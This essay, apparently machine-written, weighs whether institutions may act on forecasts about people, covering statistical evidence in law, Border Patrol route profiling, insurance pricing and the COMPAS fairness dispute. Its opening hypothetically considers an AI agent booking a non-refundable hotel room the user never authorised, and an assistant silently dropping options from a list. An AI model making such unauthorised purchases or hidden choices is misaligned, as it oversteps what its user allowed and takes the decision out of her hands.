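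The two sides disagree about the last case. The agent's 90% forecast is above the 75% it needs, and booking loses $40 on average while waiting loses $100, so a consequentialist would book. Someone who thinks that a predicted yes isn't consent would first look for a way to keep the decision open. If a refundable version of the room costs $30 more, booking it costs Maya about $27 on average, which is less than the $40, and she can cancel when she lands. The company that runs the agent could also promise to refund any booking a user rejects. In 1,000 cases like Maya's, it would refund about $40,000, while users would have lost about $100,000 by waiting. Without refunds, about 100 of those users would each lose $400 on a room they would have turned down, so that the others could avoid a smaller loss.

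If the only option is a non-refundable room at Maya's own expense, what she said before her flight matters more than the forecast. If she had said "Book me something sensible under $450", the agent would have had permission to book and could have used its forecast to choose the room. But she only asked it to look into hotels. On the consent view, it should message her, accept that she may lose the room, and perhaps suggest that next time she set a limit for bookings when it can't reach her. Askell and Carlsmith would hold the agent to a higher standard for a booking she hadn't asked for. They consider a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions.

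Asking too often, however, makes the answers less meaningful. An agent that asks Maya to confirm the hotel, the bed type, the pillow and the breakfast will teach her to press "yes" without reading, and she will then approve the $400 charge with little thought. Askell and Carlsmith consider it a fault to check in more than necessary on simple tasks. To get real consent for the important choices, an agent therefore has to guess what she would want on the minor ones.

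### Where guessing turns into deciding

Every helpful answer involves a guess about the user. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of someone who asks for "a word that means happy" and probably wants several to choose from. An assistant that may never act on a prediction of what someone wants can't answer this request. So any rule against deciding for people has to allow a lot of guessing.

A workable test of whether an AI system has left a decision to the user is whether she can still see the choice and make it differently. A system that suggests several words leaves her free to pick one or ask for more. An assistant that remembers she is vegetarian can put vegetarian restaurants at the top of a list, and she can scroll down. If it silently removes the steakhouses, it has made the decision for her, and she may not notice until she wants to take her father to one for his birthday. It also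 decides for her if it makes a purchase she can't reverse, unless she has already authorized it to.

This boundary is stricter than OpenAI's guidance in one respect. Mowshowitz reports that the Spec tells models to use remembered context silently or naturally where possible. That is reasonable for the order of a list, and few users would want a reminder of their diet with every recipe. But if the assistant leaves out an option because of something it remembers and doesn't tell the user, she can't correct a wrong guess or say that she has changed her mind. A short note that it has left out the steakhouses would be enough.

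Repeated questions can also take the decision away from the user. When an assistant first asks a user whether she wants to sleep on an angry email, it gives her something to consider. By the fourth time, she has to defend a decision she has already made, and some users will give up just to end the conversation.

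## Whether facts and predictions can be kept apart

People who want institutions to act only on what someone has done assume that facts and predictions are different kinds of thing. Defenders of forecasting disagree. They think both are judgments of probability, and that an official should ask how high the probability is, whatever evidence it is based on. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made the best-known case for this view in his work on profiling.

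On 6 January 1941, a bus forced Betty Smith off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She couldn't identify it, but only one company, Rapid Transit, was licensed to run buses on that route. To win damages, she had to show that the bus was more likely than not to be Rapid Transit's. The trial judge wouldn't let a jury consider the case, and the state's highest court agreed. It accepted that the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured her, but it wanted direct evidence.

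In *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft chapter of his book on profiling, Schauer argues that the main issue in such cases is generalization and that the numbers are incidental. Smith asked the court to assume that what was true of most buses on the route was true of this one. Insurers generalize in the same way about teenage male drivers, and so do towns that ban pit bulls, though most pit bulls may never bite anyone.

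Schauer argues more broadly that all evidence, including what courts call direct evidence, depends on generalizations. If a witness had identified the bus, believing her would have meant relying on how often people identify buses correctly at night. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) gives a numerical example. If a witness is right 70% of the time, about 30 of every 100 buses she attributes to a company belong to someone else. A court that blamed a company because it owned 70% of the buses would be wrong equally often. Yet courts accept the witness's testimony and usually reject the evidence of market share.

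The same is true of the threat in the employer example. It is an observed fact, but the manager heard about it from a colleague, who could have misheard or lied. Schauer is right that an official who acts on facts is still acting on probabilities. That leaves open whether anything besides the size of the probability matters.

### The man in the stadium

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen invented the standard test case. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators but sold only 499 tickets, so each spectator is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying. In Enoch and colleagues' starker version, only ten of the 1,000 people at a stadium event have bought tickets. The organisers pick John out of the crowd and sue him. Nobody saw how he got in, but the chance that he didn't pay is 99%.

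If the organisers sued everyone, they would be right 990 times and wrong ten times. A witness who is right 70% of the time would make 300 mistakes in 1,000 identifications. Even so, most people think it would be unfair to find against John on the numbers alone.

Schauer points out that a statistician could easily solve this by charging everyone in proportion to the probability. If a ticket costs $20, each spectator would pay $19.80. The organisers would get the $19,800 they are owed, and the ten honest spectators would lose $19.80 each. Courts almost never do this, and in criminal law hardly anyone would want them to, since it would mean giving a man seven years of a ten-year sentence because he was 70% likely to be guilty.

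Roush (2020), in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, argues that we can use probability to explain what is missing in John's case. Besides the probability that John is a gatecrasher, we can consider the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the evidence would be if he were one than if he had paid. John would be sitting in the stadium either way, so the ratio is 1, and the whole 99% comes from the base rate. Suppose a guard says he saw John climb the fence, and would say this of 70% of real climbers and 30% of other people. The ratio is then 70/30, or about 2.3, so the guard's testimony helps to distinguish John from the ten people who paid.

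Schauer's argument doesn't eliminate this difference, but the difference doesn't rule out risk scores. The employer's software flags 90% of future attackers and 5% of everyone else, so it is 18 times as likely to flag a future attacker as anyone else. By this measure, its flags are much better evidence than the guard's. Anyone who thinks the employer shouldn't act on them needs another explanation of what is wrong with the case against John.

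### A causal link to the act

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave one. In Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, a taxi causes an accident in a town where Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis. Thomson thinks people hesitate to blame Red Cab because its market share has no causal connection with the accident. She describes three kinds of evidence that would have one:

- A witness says the taxi looked red. If it was red, that explains why it looked red to him.
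- Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening, and it turned into a drunken brawl. The party would explain why one of its taxis was weaving across the road.
- Soon after the accident, a drunk driver crashed a red taxi four blocks further on. His drunkenness would explain both crashes.

Lawyers call this individualized evidence. Thomson accepts that a witness may be less reliable than a good statistic, but she thinks individualized evidence matters because a jury that convicts without it is right only by luck. She compares such a jury to a man who tells a friend, "I know you are going to lose that lottery", because the friend holds only five of the 100 tickets. If the friend throws his tickets away on this advice, he can complain even if none of them would have won.

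Thomson also answers the claim that all evidence is statistical. She cares whether evidence points to a cause or an effect of the act, and statistics can do this. For example, an employer's hiring figures may be evidence that it intends to discriminate.

An assault that hasn't happened can't have produced any evidence, such as a witness's account, but its causes may already exist. If a man is planning to hurt his manager, the plan could explain both today's threat and next week's attack, much as drunkenness explains both crashes. Some inputs to a risk score might also be causes of violence. Heavy drinking can make people violent, whereas a man's postcode may only show that he lives near people who have been arrested. So Thomson's distinction separates some inputs to a forecast from others, but doesn't rule out all forecasts.

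Her standard for a verdict is harder to meet. She wants the jury to have facts that guarantee the defendant's guilt, and to be more certain of this when a mistake would do more harm. No facts can guarantee what a man will do if he might still change his mind. Her argument is therefore a good reason not to convict anyone on a forecast, but she was writing about verdicts, not about decisions like an employer's to bar a man from the office for a week.

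### Evidence that depends on what the person does

Enoch and colleagues explain John's case differently. They call a belief sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If John had paid, there would still have been about 990 gatecrashers in the stadium, and a court relying on that number would still have found against him. A video of him climbing the fence is different because it would not have existed if he had paid.

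Enoch and colleagues then argue that courts shouldn't care for its own sake whether evidence is sensitive. They ask whether you would rather your children lived under courts that rely only on sensitive evidence, or under courts that also use statistics and convict fewer innocent people. They think it would be a kind of fetishism to choose the less accurate courts because their evidence is of a better type.

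They think the law should be wary of statistics because relying on them can weaken people's incentive to obey it, an idea they take from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence of bad character. If the court will judge John by what the crowd did, buying a ticket won't protect him, and if he knows this, he might as well climb the fence. The law gives him a reason to pay only if paying changes what happens to him. They accept that this doesn't hold for every crime. If a man decides not to rob a shop and nobody else robs it, there is no robbery for which a court could convict him on statistics.

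In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre later defended the account against Michael Pardo, who thinks courts should ask for a related property called safety. A finding is safe, roughly, if it couldn't easily have been wrong.

The employer's software does badly by this standard, despite its likelihood ratio of 18. The ratio compares different people, and future attackers tend to score higher than their colleagues, but sensitivity depends on whether one man's score would change if he decided differently. If he resolves tonight never to hit anyone, his age, work history and sick leave will be the same tomorrow, and so will his score. If employers suspended people on such scores, he would have less to gain from controlling his temper. A score that fell when his behaviour improved would avoid much of this problem.

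The incentive argument applies better to penalties than to precautions. Enoch and colleagues note that people rely on statistics without qualms when they allocate resources or try to prevent harm. You can reasonably avoid a deli's sandwiches because of its record, even if you know nothing about today's sandwiches. For the same reason, their account gives the employer little reason against offering flagged staff a talk with a counsellor.

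### Why profiles suit forecasts better than trials

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) ask in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* whether a profile is evidence of a past crime at all. Suppose people with earlier convictions make up 1% of a town but commit 80% of its burglaries. The likelihood ratio seems to be 80, so if other evidence made a suspect 50% likely to be guilty, his record would raise this to about 99%. In a real case from 1994, police data linked 95% of smuggling cases in Minneapolis to people of Hmong ancestry, who were 6% of the population. The same arithmetic would raise the probability that two Hmong brothers were guilty from 50% to more than 90%.

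Di Bello and colleagues think this confuses two claims. The figures support the generic claim that a person with this profile will commit a burglary at some point, but a court has to decide whether the suspect committed a particular burglary. The people who pick expensive locks in rich neighbourhoods during the day may have different records from burglars in general. They argue that nobody can say how much the suspect's record counts against him, if at all, without knowing how that group is made up.

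This goes a little too far, because a detective who knows nothing unusual about a burglary has some reason to start from the average for all burglaries. But the distinction is awkward for people who trust facts and distrust forecasts, because it implies that a profile is better suited to predicting a defendant's future than to proving what he did. A judge at a bail hearing wants to know whether the defendant will commit any crime, which is the generic question. Di Bello and colleagues suspect this difference is partly why people object less to profiles at bail hearings.

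Schauer later criticised the stadium example on related grounds. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021), he points out that courts don't start with a defendant and then look for something that person might have done. A risk score does start with the person, so trials and forecasts are used to answer different questions, even if both rely on probabilities.

### Checking a forecast before it comes true

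Matsumi and Solove argue in "The Prediction Society" that nobody can disprove a forecast in advance. On this view, facts and predictions differ in what a person can do about them. In a post for TeachPrivacy, the training company he founded, Solove calls this the unfalsifiability problem and lists it with three others. One is that predictions make it harder for people to escape their pasts, and the other two concern what happens after someone acts on a prediction.

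If John kept his ticket, he can use it to disprove the case against him. The man with the risk score has no such evidence, and waiting a year won't provide it, because his forecast is a probability. If the software gives him a 30% risk and he hurts nobody, that doesn't show the 30% was wrong, since the same forecast implies that about seven in ten people with his score will hurt nobody. Researchers can check whether the software is calibrated across thousands of people, but he doesn't have the data to do that. He can correct errors in his employment record, but this won't help him if the record is already accurate.

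Claims about the past can also be impossible to check. John may have thrown his ticket away, and many innocent people have no alibi. Still, somebody might find the ticket or remember selling it to him. Matsumi and Solove have identified a real difference, and it matters most when an institution has to give people a fair chance to reply before it burdens them. They also think that punishing people for predicted crimes would be wrong even if the predictions were more accurate than trials.

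### Cameras, crime forecasts and a just society

In the comparison introduced at the start, between crime forecasts and a camera system, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti try to find a better distinction than the one between facts and predictions. They assume that the city has spread its cameras evenly, but both programs still send more police to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent people are then more likely to be stopped, arrested or shot.

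Loi and colleagues reject several explanations of why the forecasts seem less fair. Higher error rates can't fully explain it, because people would still be uneasy if the city demanded strong enough evidence before acting on forecasts to make the error rates match. The harm that forecasts add to past injustice can't fully explain it either, since the cameras also bring extra police to neighbourhoods that have suffered from that injustice. Respect for people's choices doesn't explain it, because many people would be less troubled by a reoffending score based on stress hormones than by one based on income and postcode, even though nobody chooses their hormones.

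They also consider whether prediction itself is the problem. They conclude that a blanket distinction between predictive and diagnostic tools is "too crude", because police reasonably send officers to protests and busy stations before anything has happened there.

Their own proposal is to ask whether the evidence would still be informative in a society without the relevant injustice. It has four steps:

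1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Determine whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice, such as racial segregation in housing.
3. If it is, imagine a similar society without that injustice and ask whether the evidence would still tell you anything about the outcome.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. If not, it fails.

The mechanism behind the crime forecasts may begin with redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to people in Black neighbourhoods. Redlining led to segregation, which led to disinvestment, poor schools, unemployment, concentrated poverty and more crime. Without redlining and segregation, past crime in these neighbourhoods would probably be a poor predictor of future crime, so it fails the test for acceptable evidence. Camera footage passes the test because a camera records whoever is in front of it in any society.

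| Evidence | Used to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DNA or fingerprints | Who committed a crime | Passes |
| Crime records from a busy station | Where crime will happen | Passes |
| Several break-ins on one block within a few nights | Where the next one will happen | Passes |
| Credible threats made during a crime | Whether a defendant will reoffend | Passes |
| Address or employment status | Whether a defendant will reoffend | Fails |
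| Earlier convictions | Whether a defendant will reoffend | Depends on why past offenders reoffend |
| A gene that makes a drug less effective | Whether a patient will benefit from it | Passes |
| Unstable housing | Whether a patient will benefit from a drug | Fails |

Most of these are predictions, and some pass the test while others fail. Loi and colleagues place no extra restriction on evidence that passes. If evidence fails, they argue, institutions should be more cautious about using it to punish people but have an additional reason to use it to help them. A hospital shouldn't refuse a drug to a homeless patient because she is likely to miss appointments, but it could use the same forecast to arrange transport for her.

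Nobody has seen a society without these injustices, so the results are partly guesswork. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough. Witnesses would still see suspects running away in a just society, whereas postcodes probably wouldn't predict who repays a loan. That works for clear cases, but criminal records are not clear, and most risk scores for defendants depend heavily on them. The records fail the test if people reoffend because they are poor and closely policed, but may partly pass if some reoffend because of temperament, so two people could agree on every statistic and still disagree about the result.

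The test also addresses only one kind of unfairness. A blood test for an impulsive temperament would presumably pass, but someone who believes in judging people on their actions would object just as much to detaining a man because of the result.

### Threats, attempts and suspicious journeys

An attempted crime is the easiest mixed case. In another of Thomson's examples, two men who each want a third man dead shoot at him independently. One fires 95 pellets and the other fires five, and a single pellet kills him. Thomson thinks it would be unjust to convict the first man of murder just because the fatal pellet was 95% likely to be his. But both men certainly tried to kill him, so the state can punish them for that without relying on the pellet count or any forecast. It needs a forecast only if it wants to hold them longer in case they try again.

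When an employee threatens a colleague, the employer can discipline him for the threat itself, because frightening a colleague is wrong whether or not he meant it. The employer can also treat the threat as evidence that he may become violent. It is fairly good evidence because the anger behind it may also lead to an attack, he would be less likely to have made it if he had no violent plans, and he can dispute what he said or meant. But to bar him for safety reasons, the employer still has to predict whether he will act, which requires estimating how often people who make such threats carry them out.

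The US Border Patrol's monitoring of drivers is a harder case because the agency records only facts. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) report for the Associated Press that hidden cameras read number plates across much of the country. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents then ask local police to find a reason to pull the driver over, such as speeding or a dangling air freshener, and the police don't mention the tip.

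In 2022, agents noticed that Alek Schott had driven from Houston to a town about 80 miles from the Mexican border, stayed overnight and met a woman at his hotel. She was a colleague, and they were going to a business meeting. Deputies held him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. In February 2025, police stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who was driving a delivery truck to the border, for doing 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. They found no contraband but arrested him because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him, and his employer spent about $20,000 on lawyers.

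404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* reports that the Border Patrol's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Techdirt's *Predictive policing stories* describes how the practice came to light through the case of Kyle Olson, whom police in Montana stopped over an obstructed number plate and charged with drink-driving. An agent had written that Olson's finances suggested patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity".

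The suspicion that a car contains drugs is an inference about the present, but the officers act on a prediction of what a search will find. A rule limiting them to observed facts wouldn't stop them, because Schott's trip was an objective and verifiable fact, in the AI Act's phrase, though it had no direct link to a crime.

The programme doesn't clearly fail the philosophical tests either. Smuggling would causally explain an odd route, and a smuggler who quit would probably stop driving it. An officer can also check the suspicion within an hour by opening the boot. But business trips and family visits can explain the same routes, and a driver can't properly explain his journey to officers who hide why they stopped him. By Loi and colleagues' test, cash may be worse evidence than routes if people carry it because banks have excluded them.

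Nobody outside the agency knows how often the flags are right. One former agent told Tau and Burke that his searches found contraband 85% of the time once he learned which patterns to look for. An official from another region knew of no successes based on number-plate patterns alone. After searching Schott's car, the deputy said "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". The agency says it uses the cameras under a strict policy framework, but it won't describe its operations, citing national security.

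### What would settle the question

An imaginary case might settle the conceptual dispute, which better statistics can't do because the two sides could agree on all the probabilities. Suppose a risk score uses only what a man has recently said and done, and drops as soon as he abandons a violent plan. He can see the score and respond to it before anyone acts on it. It would be just as informative in a fair society, and it is as accurate as the testimony on which courts convict people. If it would still be wrong to detain him, the objection is to burdening anyone before they act, which brings back the argument from agency, and better evidence can't answer it. If detaining him would be acceptable, people who object to predictions are objecting to faults that many forecasts have but some could avoid.

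Other parts of the disagreement can be tested. If Enoch and colleagues are right about incentives, people have less reason to obey the law when their treatment depends on traits they can't change. Researchers could compare how people behave under scores based on such traits and under scores that change with their conduct. The Border Patrol could record the result of every stop it requests, including those that find nothing, and have officers search a random sample of cars on the same roads for comparison. Random searches would burden innocent drivers too, so a court might reasonably forbid them. The agency could still publish how many of the stops it requested found anything.

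## Whether it is fair to judge one person by the records of others

Insurers judged people by other people's records long before they had software to do it. A car insurer can't know whether a new customer will crash, so it sets her premium by how often similar drivers have crashed.

The usual defence of this practice is a principle called actuarial fairness, on which each customer should pay what the insurer expects them to cost. *Better Together?* (2021) traces it to the economist Kenneth Arrow, and Landes (2015), in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, defines the fair premium as follows:

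premium = probability of loss × size of loss

Suppose 1,000 drivers want cover for an accident that would cost €10,000. Half have a 2% chance of such an accident within the year, and the other half have a 6% chance. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the fair premiums are €200 and €600. The insurer collects €400,000 in total, which pays for the 40 accidents it expects.

The insurer could collect the same amount by charging everyone €400. People who believe in solidarity would prefer this if the two groups differ only through luck, because they think nobody should pay for a risk they didn't choose. A regulator could also choose prices in between, such as €300 for one group and €500 for the other. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) treats the two principles as the ends of a continuum.

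All insurance involves some solidarity, since drivers who don't crash pay for those who do. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this chance solidarity when it is among people with the same risk, and contrasts it with risk solidarity, in which low-risk people subsidise high-risk ones. Private insurers usually offer only chance solidarity, for a practical reason. If one insurer charges everyone €400, a rival can offer the low-risk drivers €250, and they will switch. The drivers who stay cost €600 each, so the first insurer has to raise its price to €600. Economists call this adverse selection, and it makes risk solidarity hard to sustain unless the law imposes it on every insurer.

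Adverse selection explains why insurers price by risk, but it doesn't make the prices fair. Some defenders add that careful people shouldn't have to pay for reckless ones, but that only justifies charging people for their choices. *Better Together?* points out that actuarial fairness applies whether or not people are responsible for their risk, so a man who inherited a weak heart would pay more for life insurance.

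An insurer can count the accidents among 500 drivers, but it can't observe one driver's probability of having an accident, so it estimates that probability from the records of groups the driver belongs to. A 24-year-old nurse who drives home at night could be grouped with young drivers, nurses or night drivers, and each group has its own accident rate and so its own "fair" premium for her. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) describes how insurers used to think of fairness as a property of groups, and how people now increasingly take it to mean that everyone pays for "their" own risk. More data lets an insurer put the nurse in a smaller group, but her premium still depends on the other members' accidents.

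### Sex and insurance premiums

The European Union has had to decide whether an accurate statistic is enough to justify charging people differently. A 2004 directive banned insurers from charging men and women different premiums, but let governments make exceptions where reliable data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium made one for life insurance. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and in March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the provision that allowed such exceptions.

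In her opinion in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, Juliane Kokott (2010), the Advocate General who advised the court, objected to insurers grouping people by sex. People have no influence over their sex, and unlike age it doesn't change in the natural course of life. She compared sex-based premiums to charging people for their risk of skin cancer according to the colour of their skin. The statistics weren't the main issue, since women do live longer on average and men do cause more serious road accidents. Kokott also accepted that insurers can't do without forecasts and that assessing groups instead of individuals is "in principle perfectly legitimate".

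Kokott also thought that insurers were mostly using sex as a proxy for other factors. How long someone lives depends heavily on their work, diet, drinking and exercise, but these are harder for an insurer to check than a customer's sex. She didn't think convenience justified using sex as "a kind of substitute criterion".

The court's own reasoning was narrower. The directive treated men and women as being in comparable situations when they buy insurance, so an exception with no end date worked against the directive's purpose. The exception lapsed on 21 December 2012. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explain that the ruling doesn't affect pricing by age or disability. Insurers may also use factors that correlate with sex, as long as these are risk factors in their own right. An insurer could presumably charge more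 for powerful cars, even if men own most of them.

Europe's insurance federation complained that the price differences rested on solid actuarial evidence and warned that some groups would pay more, according to JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011). It was right about the higher premiums. If all the low-risk drivers in the example were women and all the high-risk ones men, a ban on using sex would double the women's premium to €400 unless the insurer found another way to tell the groups apart. The EU accepted such increases to end pricing by sex but not to end pricing by disability, though people rarely choose that either. So the ruling shows that a true statistic can be an unacceptable reason for charging someone more, but it doesn't commit the EU to solidarity in general.

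### The right to be treated as an individual

Lawyers and philosophers often object to group statistics by saying that everyone has a right to be treated as an individual. A US appeal court applied this principle strictly in the case of Charles Shonubi, who had smuggled heroin into the country on eight trips. His sentence depended on the total amount, which the trial court estimated by multiplying the quantity he was caught with by eight. After he appealed successfully, prosecutors used the average amounts that officers had seized from other smugglers at the same airport. In 1997 the appeal court rejected that too, because the statistics "relate to drug trafficking generally and not to Shonubi specifically".

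The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that the right to be treated as an individual rules out statistics. In *"We Are All Different"* (2011), he argues that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information about them that is reasonably available, including figures about similar people. A doctor who ignored how a drug had worked in other patients of the same age would give her patient worse care without treating the patient any more as an individual. On this account, an insurer may consider a customer's age, but it must also consider her driving record if it can easily check it.

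Lippert-Rasmussen also points out that more personal treatment can leave people worse off and can conflict with applying the same law to everyone. He is correct that the right to be treated as an individual can't simply be a demand for more detail, since a model that uses hundreds of facts about a man is already very detailed. But many people who object to statistics don't want to be treated worse because of what somebody else did, and more data doesn't answer that complaint.

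Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed 19 people in a small British city fictional decisions made by computers. In one, an insurer refuses a driver called Sarah its cheapest premium and explains that a similar customer, Claire, had an accident the following year. Participants often rejected this kind of reasoning, and one said of another case that Joel's bad performance didn't mean Jing would perform badly. Some were more comfortable with judging people by their own past, such as refusing a loan to someone who had failed to pay off debts. But one also thought it understandable that young men pay more for car insurance. The sample is too small to show how common these opinions are.

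Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue in *People are not coins* that the distinction these participants drew is morally sound. They compare two models for pricing Sarah's kind of policy, one trained only on the customer's own driving history and the other on many drivers, some of whom resemble her. They think using the second model is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, because it treats her as an example of a type. Many things can outweigh it. For example, a doctor in an emergency should use group statistics if they improve the patient's chances, and anyone may use them when information about the individual is unavailable or too expensive.

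Frederick Schauer argues that all evidence rests on generalizations, which seems to threaten the distinction between judging a person by their own record and by the records of others. Viganò and colleagues reply that you can learn how a coin lands by tossing it a thousand times or by tossing a thousand similar coins once each. Both methods produce a generalization, but only the first produces one about that coin alone.

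One person's record rarely contains enough events to estimate that person's risk. Most drivers have few accidents, and a person can die of cancer only once. Even an insurer that looks only at how often a driver speeds needs other drivers' accident records to work out how much speeding raises her risk. Nearly every useful forecast therefore depends on other people's records. Fairness seems to depend less on whose records the insurer uses than on whether the driver can control what it measures, as she can with her speeding but not with her age.

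### Factors that people can avoid

The philosopher Renée Jorgensen makes this kind of control central to her account of the right. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that treating people as individuals means distributing the benefits and burdens of the law fairly among them. A crime committed by one man doesn't weaken his neighbour's claim to be left alone, even if they are the same age and live on the same street. The state may still use statistics, but each factor that counts against people in criminal law has to meet three conditions:

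- **Control:** People must have a real chance to avoid the factor by choice.
- **Transparency:** They must be able to find out that the state uses it, and roughly how.
- **Burdens:** If it imposes extra burdens that people can't avoid, the same people must gain enough from its use to outweigh them.

These conditions exclude race, sex and age. They also exclude neighbourhood, income, education and having friends with arrest records, which people could change in theory but often can't in practice. Buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which bomb-makers use, could meet them. A farmer who needs it would face some extra questions, but he could know that in advance.

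Police might object that criminals will avoid any factor the state announces. Jorgensen replies that such avoidance is often good. Someone who stops buying the ingredients for a bomb will find it harder to build one. Similarly, law schools openly use an admissions test that measures reasoning, and applicants who practise for it become better at reasoning. Avoiding the factor defeats the purpose only when the factor has little to do with the crime, and then the state has a weak justification for burdening people because of it.

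Limiting scores to factors a person can control isn't enough, since a man's score could still drop when he got married. Jorgensen quotes Barbara Underwood's warning that officials should also leave alone behaviour that people generally regard as private. These exclusions may leave very little to use, and Jorgensen doubts that a street crime score built only from the permitted factors would be accurate enough to justify its use. She is more hopeful about fraud and wage theft, where one offender can harm many victims and the people under extra scrutiny are usually wealthier.

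Her account also gives a reason not to allow every supportive use of a forecast. The people with low risk scores are mostly those who have a job and a stable home, so a court that used scores only to waive bail for low-risk defendants would release them while poorer defendants stayed in jail. Jorgensen fears that the public would then lose interest in reforming bail, because the people still in jail would have little political influence. That is a guess about politics, and she admits that the policy may still be an improvement.

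### What other people's data can reveal

People can avoid a factor only if they know what it reveals about them. In 2012, news reports described American retailers that identified pregnant customers from their shopping. The retailers had tracked many customers' purchases, noted which customers later bought baby products, and looked for earlier changes in what those women bought. They could then send baby advertisements to a new customer who had told nobody that she was pregnant.

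The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff calls the interest at stake predictive privacy. On the definition in Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive privacy*, someone violates it when three things are true:

1. They estimate something sensitive about a person or group, either against their will or without their knowledge.
2. They do so using data about many other people.
3. The estimate leads to decisions that affect somebody's well-being or freedom.

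An estimate meets the definition even if it is wrong. It can be an inference about the present, such as the pregnancy, or a forecast.

Ordinary privacy rules don't handle this well, because they mostly protect people from the misuse of their own data. Even if the earlier shoppers all agreed to share their receipts and the shop removed their names, the new customer isn't protected. She may also have agreed to let the shop record what she buys without realising that her purchases could reveal a pregnancy.

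Mühlhoff concludes that privacy is collective, and that everyone has a duty to ensure the data they give to companies doesn't harm others. It is hard to see how one shopper could fulfil this duty, since a predictive model would work just as well without her receipts. Restricting who may use such models, and for what, would be more effective. The restrictions would need to be selective, because doctors also learned from other people's data that smoking causes cancer. Mühlhoff accepts that such knowledge is valuable and would decide case by case who may use a model and who benefits.

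### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica complained on behalf of a group rather than an individual. Its reporters obtained COMPAS risk scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of them the police arrested again within two years.

ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of Black defendants as low risk. A later analysis, which Jorgensen cites, found a smaller gap in false positive rates, at 40.4% for Black defendants and 25.4% for white defendants.

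Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. Police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS had rated as medium or high risk, so a judge could draw about the same conclusion from the rating whatever the defendant's race. Northpointe's defenders also argued that the scores were calibrated within each group, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rates of rearrest.

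Both sides had their figures right. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the following equation connects them:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who are not rearrested whom the tool flags anyway.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group whom police rearrest.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people whom police rearrest.
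- FNR is the false negative rate, or miss rate, the share of rearrested people whom the tool failed to flag.

The equation can be derived by counting people. In a group of N people, police rearrest p × N, and the tool correctly flags a fraction 1 − FNR of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who are not rearrested gives the false positive rate.

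Suppose a tool flags people it predicts will be rearrested. In each of two groups, 60% of the people it flags are rearrested, and it fails to flag 35% of those who are rearrested. The groups differ only in their overall rearrest rates, which are 50% and 30%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 600 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 300 | 300 |
| Rearrested and flagged | 195 | 195 |
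| Not rearrested | 300 | 700 |
| Not rearrested but flagged | 130 | 130 |
| Positive predictive value | 195/325 = 60% | 195/325 = 60% |
| Miss rate | 105/300 = 35% | 105/300 = 35% |
| False positive rate | 130/300 = 43% | 130/700 = 19% |

The tool wrongly flags 130 people in each group. In the group with the higher base rate, only 300 people stay out of trouble, so each of them is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as someone who stays out of trouble in the other group.

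A developer could equalise the false positive rates only by making the groups unequal on another measure. To lower one group's rate from 43% to 19% while the flags stayed right 60% of the time, the tool would have to miss 72% of rearrests in that group instead of 35%. If the miss rate stayed at 35%, the flags would have to be right 78% of the time in that group and 60% in the other, so a flag would no longer mean the same for everyone. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the flags are never wrong. In Broward County, police rearrested about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones.

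### Which error rates should be equal

Judges and defendants have reasons to care about different measures of a prediction tool's accuracy. A judge looking at a flagged defendant needs to know how often the tool's flags are right, while a defendant who is going to stay out of trouble would rather know how likely the tool is to flag him anyway.

*Measuring the right thing* (2025) supports Northpointe's test for insurance. If people with similar risks should share costs equally, then a given premium should reflect the same risk in every group, which leads to equal predictive values. This argument doesn't carry over to bail, since an insurance customer who pays a fair premium gets cover of equal value, while a man who stays in jail because of a correct average gets nothing in return.

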